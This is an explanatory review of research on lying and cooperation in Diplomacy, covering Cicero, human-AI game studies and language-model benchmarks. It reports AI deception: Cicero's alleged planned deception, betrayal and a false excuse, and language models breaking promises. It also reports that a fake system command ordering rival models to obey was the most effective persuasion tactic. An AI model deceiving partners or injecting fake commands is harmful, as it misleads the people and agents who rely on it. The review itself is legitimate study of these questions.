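The model does not explain successful lies, because nobody in it tells one. In equilibrium, France knows how Germany chooses its words, and when Germany says "high", the threat is at least 0.47. Conflicting interests make Germany vague, but France is not fooled on average. To explain successful lies, a theory must include a listener who either is unsure what kind of speaker it faces or takes words at face value.

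In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel studied a listener who doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy and can find out only by experience. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to gain trust, then lie when more is at stake.

A small example shows how accurate beliefs can go along with successful lies. Suppose Turkey promises not to attack Budapest. If Austria moves its army elsewhere, it gains 2 points if Turkey keeps the promise and loses 3 if Turkey breaks it. Austria correctly thinks that 70% of players in Turkey's position are loyal and the rest will attack. Trusting Turkey is worth

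0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5

points on average, so Austria should trust it. Austria has made no mistake, yet the lie works three times in ten.

A disloyal Turkey can also keep its first promise and break a later one. If 70% of players are loyal and half of the disloyal ones keep their first promise, a Turkey that has kept one is loyal with probability 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%. Austria can then reasonably risk more on the second promise.

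Other models include listeners who believe what they hear. In *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* (2007), Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani found that speakers then exaggerate. Alert listeners allow for this, but credulous ones end up with false beliefs. Crawford showed in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) that credulous players can make lying worthwhile even between opponents. Suppose 20% of rock-paper-scissors players believe any announcement and the rest choose at random. Ann can announce rock and play scissors. She beats the believers, who play paper, and breaks even on average against everyone else, so she gains an average of 0.2 points per round.

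The rule that complete opponents ignore each other therefore applies only to players who reason well and expect others to do the same, and real Diplomacy players may not. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues tested how well players judge each other's honesty. Experienced players labelled each message they sent as true or false, and each message they received as believable or suspicious. Senders labelled about one in twenty of the 17,289 messages as lies.

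The recipients were poor at spotting lies. Their F-score, which combines the share of lies they caught with the share of their suspicions that were right, was a little over 0.2 out of 1. A program that took account of the conversation and the balance of power did nearly as well. When nineteen messages out of twenty are honest, suspicion is usually wrong. Players who suspected everybody would also find it hard to form an alliance.

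### How Cicero chose its words

Cicero combined a language model with a planner similar to the one in Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. Since some of those messages were lies, the model might have learned to write messages that misrepresented Cicero's plans.

To prevent this, the researchers labelled each message with an "intent", the orders that its sender and recipient would probably give if the conversation ended there. They did not use the players' real orders as labels, because a liar's orders don't match what they said. Instead, they trained a separate network to infer the orders from the conversation, leaving out turns that probably involved lies. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that they estimated how likely a message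 like "you lied to me last turn" was to follow each turn, and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

The language model therefore still learned from lies, but it learned to connect a lie with the plan the liar pretended to have. If the researchers gave it Cicero's real plan during a game, it should write a message describing that plan.

In a game, Cicero went through these steps:

1. *Predict the other players.* A network estimated each player's orders from the board and the conversations. The planner then gave more weight to orders that would benefit the player giving them.
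2. *Choose its own orders.* The planner picked the orders with the best expected score, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation.
3. *Choose what to ask for.* From the orders that the recipient was fairly likely to give, the planner picked the ones that would help Cicero most.
4. *Write a message.* The language model drafted messages to fit these two sets of orders.
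5. *Filter the drafts.* Other programs removed drafts that were nonsensical, offensive, inconsistent with the plan or likely to lower Cicero's score.

Cicero repeated this whenever it sent or received a message. At the end of the turn it played its most recent plan.

Cicero, which had no lie detector, judged a message partly by whether the sender would benefit from doing what the message said. In one example, Cicero plays France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees and asks only that the French fleet withdraw, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and moves the fleet away. If England demands that France also leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero moves the fleet but keeps its armies where they can defend the coast. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of who gains from a deal to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

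The final filter made Cicero selective about what it revealed. For each draft, it estimated how the message would change the recipient's orders and how that would affect Cicero's score. When the choice of draft mattered enough, it discarded the worst three of eight drafts. Brown and colleagues compare this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't announce rock and then play it.

Cicero entered 40 games in an online league in 2022, against 82 people who did not know they were playing a program. Each negotiation lasted five minutes. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed Cicero was a program.

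### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta AI presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their method had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and team member Mike Lewis said publicly that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally. The team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero always gave its language model the orders it really planned to play. It might change the plan later, or withhold details from a player it was about to attack. Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* reported that early versions had been outright deceptive, and that the researchers added filters in response.

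Park and colleagues, however, went through transcripts of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". They described three kinds of behaviour.

- *Planned deception.* As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- *Betrayal.* As Austria, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
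- *Plain falsehood.* After a technical fault had kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The charge has stuck. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats it in a discussion of dangerous AI capabilities.

Meta's defence is that Cicero changed its plans. This is plausible for the agreement with Russia, but Park and colleagues reject it for the North Sea, because Cicero had agreed to attack before it promised to defend. *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the defence could technically still hold. Cicero made a new plan after every message, so it might have planned to attack, then to defend, then to attack again, and described each plan accurately. But the post calls this an absurd way to think about honesty. A plan that can change every few seconds hardly counts as an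 intention, and England loses its position whether or not Cicero described its plans accurately.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Meta compares each message with the plan that produced it, while Park and colleagues look at the whole pattern and its effect on the victim. But Cicero's design also suggests explanations that don't fully match either view.

Cicero planned only its orders for the current turn. For later turns, it gave the language model a guess at what people usually do next. So when it proposed a long alliance, it had no long-term plan to keep or break, and the other player couldn't know that. Such a promise was neither a lie nor an honest commitment.

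The filters also let some contradictions through. In a test on 1,013 messages from an earlier version of Cicero, 20 contradicted the plan. The filter for such messages caught 65% of them and missed about seven. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game in the league, so at the same rates it would have sent roughly one contradictory message per game by mistake.

The filter that protected Cicero's score is harder to reconcile with Meta's description. If Cicero planned to attack England, a frank message would usually lower its expected score, so friendly or vague drafts were more likely to pass the filter. Each message might be consistent with the plan, even if together they gave England a false impression that helped Cicero. That would come close to deception under either definition.

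Unlike the transcripts alone, a record of the plan behind each message could show which explanation fits the North Sea case, because it would reveal whether Cicero had already planned the attack when it promised to defend England.

The girlfriend message is the weakest of the three examples as evidence of a learned strategy. Brown and colleagues report that the language model often invented details about its personal life, because people chat about such things during games, and that they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have made the other player trust Cicero more. Even if it did, the planner could not have chosen the excuse to protect Cicero's disguise, because it dealt only with orders. The researchers chose the disguise because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and expected players to treat a known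 program differently. They told everyone afterwards.

*we need to talk about cicero* also argues that Cicero's mixture of honesty and deception must have been close to the best one, because occasional deception helps in Diplomacy and Cicero won a lot. This doesn't follow, because Cicero might have won through its moves, regardless of what it said.

### Games with people who knew about Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested that possibility. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

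The kind of message made almost no difference to how many supply centres a power gained. Messages about moves did best, adding about 0.2 centres compared with random messages, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Copies of Cicero already plan in the same way, though, so they may need to talk less than people do.

The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew that some of their opponents were programs. Before each negotiation they entered the orders they planned to give, and they marked every message they sent or received as true or false. Wongkamjan and colleagues also trained a program to pick out the moves that people promised or suggested in 27,665 messages. This gave them two measures:

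- a player breaks a commitment by promising an order and not giving it;
- a player persuades another if the other gives a suggested order that was not in the original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

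People broke their commitments more often than Cicero did and were about twice as successful at persuading each other. These figures don't support the description of Cicero as an expert liar, but they are rough. When experts checked a sample of the broken commitments found by the detection program, only about half were real. The program also checked only promised moves, so it missed cases where somebody agreed to an alliance without intending to honour it.

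The players nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Like the players in Peskov and colleagues' study, they were poor at spotting lies. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five were, and they missed 40 of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but both are percentages of all the messages that people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, so a message to Cicero was about 2.7 times as likely to be a lie as a message to a person, rather than six times. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to Cicero because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

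Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. It is more convincing that Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, while as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero knows what moves to make but "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". The experiment supports his first claim more firmly than his second. Players who expected a program became quite good at identifying it (their average F-score rose from 0.58 after one turn to 0.81 at the end), and they may have resisted its suggestions for that reason. Cicero also tended to ask players for orders they were likely to give anyway, so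 it had less room to change their minds.

A direct test would have people play full-press games against a talking Cicero and a silent one, with everything else the same. The Meta team, writing as MetaAI_Official, said it had not tried a silent version because people would find it frustrating, refuse to cooperate and quickly recognise it as a program. If so, Cicero needed to talk well enough for people to accept it as a partner, even if most of its advantage came from planning moves well.

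Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, separated the two skills in another way, by using Cicero as an adviser. In 12 games, 41 players received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, assigned at random each turn. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves but only 6.3% of the messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. Players gained the most centres when they received both kinds of advice, and did worse with only messages than with no advice. Acceptance rates for messages were low partly because many players rewrote suggestions in their own words before sending them.

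## How language models score on the three games

Cicero, KataGo and the Hanabi programs each play only one game, so none of them can be tested on all three. General-purpose language models can attempt any game described to them in words. If Diplomacy, Hanabi and Go test different abilities, some models should do well at one game and badly at another.

The same models could lead in all three games even if each game called for separate skills, because newer and larger language models tend to be better at most things. Similarly, older children are usually both taller and better at spelling than younger ones, though height has nothing to do with spelling. Differences between the rankings are therefore more informative than similarities about whether the games call for the same skills.

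### The same models on board games, Hanabi and Diplomacy

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a direct comparison. It tested language models on three competitive board games (tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess), on Hanabi with two to five players, and on Diplomacy with and without messages. On each turn, a model received a description of the position, the relevant history and a list of legal moves. After an illegal move, it could try again up to ten times, and it lost automatically if every retry failed.

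Every model lost every game of Connect Four and chess against specialised programs. To tell the models apart, Yao and colleagues also counted how often each model chose one of the program's three top-rated moves. The next table covers the five models with results in chess, Hanabi and Diplomacy. The Hanabi figure is the average over the four team sizes, and the Diplomacy figure is the number of supply centres held at the end of games with four agents.

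| Model | Chess moves in the top three | Hanabi score | Centres without messages | Centres with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | 45.9% | 15.1 | 17 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 47.8% | 11.6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4-turbo (2023) | 38.7% | 5.5 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 32.2% | 5.2 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 35.9% | 3.0 | 0 | 5 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The rank correlations for these five models are as follows.

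| | Hanabi | Diplomacy without messages | Diplomacy with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Hanabi | – | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The silent game ranks the models almost exactly as Hanabi does, and the order changes once they can talk, roughly as advocates of full-press Diplomacy would expect. But GPT-4o accounts for most of the change. Without it, the other four models rank in the same order in chess and in Diplomacy with messages. GPT-4o's last place in chess is also doubtful, because it earned a much higher rating than Claude 3.5 Haiku (1255 against 1041) when the models played each other.

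The other surprise is that o1 ended with 17 centres without messages but 10 when it could negotiate. An earlier version, o1-preview, fell from 15 to 11. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts the planning of otherwise capable models. Their other figures also allow the explanation that o1 gained fewer centres because it made peace with players it would otherwise have attacked. With messages, the share of its moves that succeeded rose from 70% to 85%, and the share of its attacks that succeeded rose from 44% to 83%, so its planning doesn't seem to have been disrupted. It was also the most peaceful negotiator, based on another language model's classification of 1,864 messages, and the other players accepted its proposals most often (67% of the time).

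Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, point out that SPIN-Bench does not report how many Hanabi games each team played or which shuffles of the deck it used. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 6.0 with two players in SPIN-Bench, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues gave it a simple prompt. The low score was already suspicious because the same model scored 16.0 there with three players. Substituting the new result would raise DeepSeek-R1's average from 11.6 to 13.6, but the model would still rank second to o1.

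### Seventeen models at Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues ran a larger and better documented Hanabi test. They had each of 17 models play ten games at each team size from two to five, using the same shuffles for every model. Each team consisted of separate copies of one model. A team that lost its third life kept its points instead of dropping to zero, so these scores are slightly higher than they would be under the official rules.

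The researchers varied how much help the models got with keeping track of the game.

- *Watson* describes the position and what each player has learned directly from hints.
- *Sherlock* adds a list of what each hidden card could still be, which the game software works out from earlier hints. It also gives some strategic advice and asks the model to estimate probabilities.
- *Mycroft* takes most of this help away. The model has to make its own deductions and write them down for its next turn.

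Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, generally scored above 13, and other models below 10. The best models, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, did about as well as a weak human team.

| Players | Approximate score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Language models without extended reasoning | Below 10 |
| Best reasoning models | 15 to 18 |
| Experienced human players | 18 to 23 |
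| R3D2, a program trained to play Hanabi with any team size | 20 or more with two to four players, 18 with five |
| Specialised programs that search ahead | Above 23 |

Much of the difference between models came from how well they kept track of the game. The Sherlock prompt raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by about 2.7 points on average, but it lowered the scores of nearly all the models without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points. Switching from Sherlock to Mycroft lowered o3's score by only about 1.2 points, but it lowered the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 3.7. A model that is good at working out why a teammate gave a hint can therefore still do badly at Hanabi because it forgets who knows what.

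Ramesh and colleagues also mixed two models in one team. Under Mycroft, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between those averages. In five-player games, the one Grok-3-mini player added about 1.7 points.

Specialised Hanabi programs, by contrast, scored far worse when they changed partners. The language models had never trained together at Hanabi, so they had no private conventions that a new partner wouldn't know, and they may have picked up similar ideas about hints from human writing. Their scores were also lower to begin with, which left less room for a drop. However, Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models, and two models that interpret hints differently from each other might do worse.

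To avoid comparing models that differ in general ability, their last experiment changed one model's Hanabi skill and tested whether its other abilities changed too. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ratings of possible moves in Hanabi games that o3 had played. With the Sherlock prompt, its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, to about 12. They then gave it several other tests without further training.

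| Test | Before Hanabi training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first run | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing game, second run | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| Questions about events in very long texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 48.7% | 50.0% |

In the guessing game, ten agents each choose a number and try to make the total match a hidden target. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Training on Hanabi improved the model's results much more here than in mathematics, which suggests that it taught the model something useful for coordinating with others. But the model also improved at questions about long texts, so part of the gain may have come from getting better at keeping track of a changing situation. Ramesh and colleagues did not test the trained model on Diplomacy. If its results had improved in the silent game but not in full-press, that would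 have been good evidence that negotiation requires something Hanabi doesn't teach.

### A Diplomacy benchmark with six identical opponents

A game of Diplomacy takes a long time to play and a lot of text to describe. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote a harness, the software that connects a language model to a game, so that ordinary models could play full-press Diplomacy without special training. A turn works like this:

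1. The harness describes the board in words. For each of the model's units, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres to capture.
2. The players exchange private or public messages, in three rounds.
3. Each model writes itself a summary of what it agreed, what it plans to do and whether it means to keep its agreements. It also rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.
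4. Each model gives its orders. If a reply is late or unusable, the harness asks again, and if that fails, the unit holds its position.

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from 2025. The games stopped in the in-game year 1925 if nobody had won. Testing a model cost between $15 and $250.

The score for a game is

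last year alive + centres held + (final year − year of victory, if the model wins).

The published scores make sense if 1925 counts as 25. A France that survives to the end with 14 centres would then score 25 + 14 = 39, one that loses its last centre in 1910 would score 10, and one that wins with 18 centres in 1915 would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. France begins with three centres, so surviving with only those would score 28.

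All the models in the next table date from 2025, except Llama-3.3-70B, which came out in December 2024. The last column gives their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

| Model | Diplomacy score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
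| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The test separates strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank the top six because their margins of error overlap. Gemma-3-12B, at the bottom, scored barely more than it would have by keeping its original centres.

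The correlation between the Diplomacy scores and the Arena ratings is 0.65, which Duffy and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly. The result is mixed for anyone who wants Diplomacy to measure something that other tests miss, because general quality, as judged by Arena voters, accounts for about 42% of the variation in scores (0.65 squared). Most of the correlation comes from the difference between the five models rated 1396 or higher and the seven rated below 1350. Among those seven, models with higher Arena ratings tended to do worse at Diplomacy, with a correlation of about −0.5, but their ratings are all within 33 points of each other, so this could easily be chance.

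Llama-3.3-70B averaged only 1.3 points at Hanabi in SPIN-Bench, the lowest of any model listed there. At Diplomacy, however, it came sixth of the 12 models, 2.7 points ahead of Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the reasoning models that generally scored above 13 at Hanabi in the test by Ramesh and colleagues. This is the clearest sign in these results that a model can be very poor at one game and respectable at the other. The evidence is still thin, because the two Hanabi scores come from different tests, one of which produced a misleading figure for DeepSeek-R1, and the 2.7-point gap at Diplomacy is not much larger than the margin of error on either score.

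The ranking is also limited because each model played against six copies of one weak model, Devstral-Small. DORA, which learned without human games, did well or badly depending on which program played the other six powers, and language models seem to adapt to their opponents too. Duffy and colleagues describe two games played by Kimi-K2, which had been almost equal to o3 against six copies of Devstral-Small. In one, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, then invaded even though Italy had done everything it asked. In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Kimi-K2 agreed to hand over Constantinople when it could have defended itself, and it had no centres left by the end of 1905.

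### With and without messages

Duffy and colleagues noticed that the other powers stayed on good terms with o3 even as it grew, but turned against Kimi-K2. They wondered whether o3's alliances were limiting its growth, because it tended not to attack its allies, so they ran the same test without messages.

| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|
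| With messages | 0.65 points | 79% |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 2% |

The result fits their explanation and resembles o1's result in SPIN-Bench. In both cases, a model that got on well with others gained less when it could talk to them. But the lead changed by only about 2.5 points, less than the margin of error on either model's score with messages, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that talking made a difference. A benchmark that used more games, or tested every model both with and without messages, could settle the question.

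If the explanation is right, a player who keeps an alliance until 1925 may end up with fewer centres than one who breaks it, and the scoring formula gives no credit for the alliance itself.

### The effect of prompts

The wording of a model's instructions can matter more than which model is playing. In Diplomacy, small models tended to leave their units where they were, so Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions. Hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1% of Mistral-Small's orders. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 games out of 10 with the original instructions and 9 out of 10 with the most aggressive ones. Ten games each give only a rough estimate of the effect, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck.

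The ranking of 12 models used plain instructions to show how each behaves by default. Some of the weaker models may therefore have scored badly because they were passive, which a few more sentences in the prompt can partly correct. Prompts can also change how a model negotiates. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* mentions earlier work in which prompts alone made cooperative negotiators adversarial.

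Softmax's *Cogplomacy* is an online Diplomacy league in which entrants write prompts and the language model Claude plays every seat that uses one. After 475 rounds, the seven entrants' ratings ranged from 850 to 1158. Because the same model plays all of these seats, the ratings compare prompts rather than language models.

Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion by replaying a single turn from a game in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method, and counted how often another power changed its stance. Lies worked 11% of the time, and lies and apologies both did better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The most successful method, at 31%, was a fake system command ordering the other model to obey. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, so these figures mostly show which methods work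 on Mistral-Small. A human player would probably ignore a fake command, so a model could become much better at persuading other models without getting any better at negotiating with people.

### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues measured how reliably four models kept their promises over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out a promise from the messages that a model sent as France. A second copy read France's next orders and decided whether France had kept the promise. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between.

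| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These rates can't be compared with Cicero's much lower rate, because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided Cicero's broken commitments by all the messages it sent, most of which contained no commitment.

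The judge is also only moderately reliable. Duffy and colleagues checked 50 messages using three copies of GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness. The copies agreed 84% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.5. This implies that random answers in the same proportions would have agreed about 68% of the time. Since all three copies were the same model, the check couldn't reveal a mistake they all made. Comparing their answers with human players' answers would have been a better test.

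A model can also break a promise by accident. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Promises of support were especially easy to break this way because the harness gave each model a list of its possible orders but left out support for other players' units, so a model had to work out the correct order by itself.

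The models kept the easy promises and broke those that would have restricted them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that this shows the models understood the strategic cost of their promises, but honest models whose orders often failed would produce the same pattern. A unit whose order fails stays where it is, which breaks a promise to support or attack but usually keeps a promise to stay out of the way.

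The first two columns are therefore better evidence of bad faith, because a model usually has to order a valid attack to break a promise not to attack. The four models differed most in how often they broke these promises. Kimi-K2 broke them more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet their Diplomacy scores were only 1.1 points apart. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), an account of earlier exhibition games, reported that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray. The benchmark results give little support to the idea that lying made them successful.

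Cogplomacy lets players attach formal pledges to their messages, such as a pledge to keep out of a province, and the software records a "stab" whenever a player breaks one. No judge has to interpret the wording, although a stab could still be accidental.

To separate lies from mistakes, researchers also need to know what a model was planning when it made the promise. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested this by having three models play six simple repeated games. In each round, the models wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted the model's private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. If that is also true of larger games, a model's rate of broken promises in Diplomacy would be a poor measure of its honesty elsewhere.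 Duffy and colleagues already use their Diplomacy harness to ask each model whether it intends to keep its agreements, so they could make a similar comparison.

### Chess in place of Go, and models from 2026

SPIN-Bench tests language models on chess instead of Go. So does Game Arena, a platform where Google DeepMind and the data-science company Kaggle have language models play each other. Chess is a reasonable substitute for some purposes because, like Go, it is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information. But you can't tell from a model's chess rating how well it would play Go, which has a larger board and far more possible moves.

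In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places on Game Arena in chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden teams that depends on talking and lying, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* adds that both models were much better at chess than the Gemini 2.5 generation. These results are evidence against the idea that different kinds of game have different winners, and they are what one would expect if newer models were better at everything. They don't rule out separate skills, and the leaders' results don't show whether the models below them came in the same order in each game.

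In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that is built around a small language model and learns from its own games. One part plays, while another searches the game records for useful sequences of moves and stores them as "skills", with notes on when to use each one. The playing part can look up these skills in later games. One Diplomacy skill, for example, is to scout the borders at the start of the game and find out what the neighbours intend.

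Wu and colleagues tested the system on six games, including Diplomacy. On the single-player games, it earned on average 25.1% more reward than four leading language models. On the multi-player games that involve social reasoning, Wu and colleagues describe it only as competitive with those models. Reusing what worked before may help less when the other players can change their behaviour in response. But the two groups of games differ in many other ways, including how they are scored, so these results can't show that the other players caused the difference.

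## What a Diplomacy score measures

A Diplomacy score can reflect things other than cooperation and deception, the abilities that the game's advocates say it tests. A program can win through clever moves, lose through badly written orders, or do well because it was assigned Turkey and faced six weak opponents. Test designers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability they say it measures. Similarly, a pupil who fails an arithmetic test written in difficult French may be bad at arithmetic or bad at French.

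### Separating negotiation from moves

Cicero persuaded the people it played only about half as well as they persuaded each other, but it still ended its games with more centres than they did, probably because it chose better moves. Language models also have to write orders that the game will accept. When Duffy and colleagues replayed one turn many times, Devstral-Small's orders succeeded more often if the prompt left out the orders from earlier turns. A prompt change like that could raise a model's score without making it a better ally.

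Comparing a program's scores with and without messages gives some idea of how much talking helps it, but the difference is hard to interpret. Players in the silent game still form alliances through their orders, so scores there also reflect social skill. With messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was smaller, possibly because o3 kept its alliances. A researcher who looked only at the change in score might wrongly conclude that o3 negotiated poorly.

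Researchers have instead scored the negotiation itself, by counting useful support orders and broken promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* scores the style of players' messages. A small language model labelled messages from human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. The researchers then compared each player's tactics in a game year with the centres that player gained or lost.

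All eight tactics correlated positively but weakly with centres gained, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Each tactic therefore accounts for between 2% and 6% of the variation in centres gained. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always predicting the more common outcome.

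Negotiation and success are therefore related in human games, but too loosely for either to be used as a measure of the other. It is also unclear whether negotiation leads to success or the reverse. Eventual winners used more of these tactics than losers, even when both held the same number of centres, but a player with a promising position may have more moves to discuss and more neighbours to reassure.

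To separate diplomacy from conquest, Duffy and colleagues also use their harness to record how friendly the other powers feel towards each model, and they compare models whose forces are the same size. Without this matching, a model that conquered nothing would look like an excellent diplomat, because players usually turn against anyone who grows. Together with centres and broken promises, this measure describes a model more fully than a single score could, but it leaves researchers with no simple way to say which model is best.

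### Dependence on the other six players

DORA's results changed completely depending on the other programs in the game. DipNet is a milder case, but more worrying for anyone who wants to rank programs, because its imitation and self-play versions had almost the same rating from mixed games. Paquette and colleagues also played 1,000 games with one copy of each version against six copies of the other.

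| Lone program | Other six | Won | Held the most centres, nobody won | Survived | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Imitation | 14.0% | 3.5% | 42.9% | 39.6% |
| Imitation | Self-play | 6.2% | 0.3% | 41.4% | 52.1% |

When one copy of the self-play version played against six copies of the imitation version, it came first in 17.5% of games, either by winning or by holding the most centres. This is slightly more than an equal share of 14.3%. When one copy of the imitation version played against six copies of the self-play version, it came first in only 6.5% of games. The two programs look nearly equal in the first matchup, while the self-play version looks far stronger in the second. However, its rating is slightly lower than the imitation version's.

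A rating gives each program one number, so it can't show that a program does well with some players and badly with others. The rating also depends on which programs the organisers included. Researchers can partly address this by publishing results for several groups of opponents, with each program outnumbered in turn. Duffy and colleagues instead used six copies of Devstral-Small as the opponents in every test. This makes their results repeatable, but a high score then shows that a model is good at handling Devstral-Small.

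This dependence is arguably a virtue, since a test of cooperation ought to give different results with different partners. But it means that researchers cannot report a program's cooperative ability without also reporting who its partners were.

### Seven unequal starting positions

The human games that Paquette and colleagues collected show how much the seven powers differ.

| Power | Won outright | Shared a draw | Eliminated |
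|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 7.2% | 43.1% | 26.0% |
| Russia | 6.6% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| France | 6.1% | 43.8% | 25.7% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 35.9% | 40.4% |
| England | 4.6% | 43.7% | 29.1% |
| Austria | 4.3% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| Italy | 3.6% | 36.5% | 40.2% |

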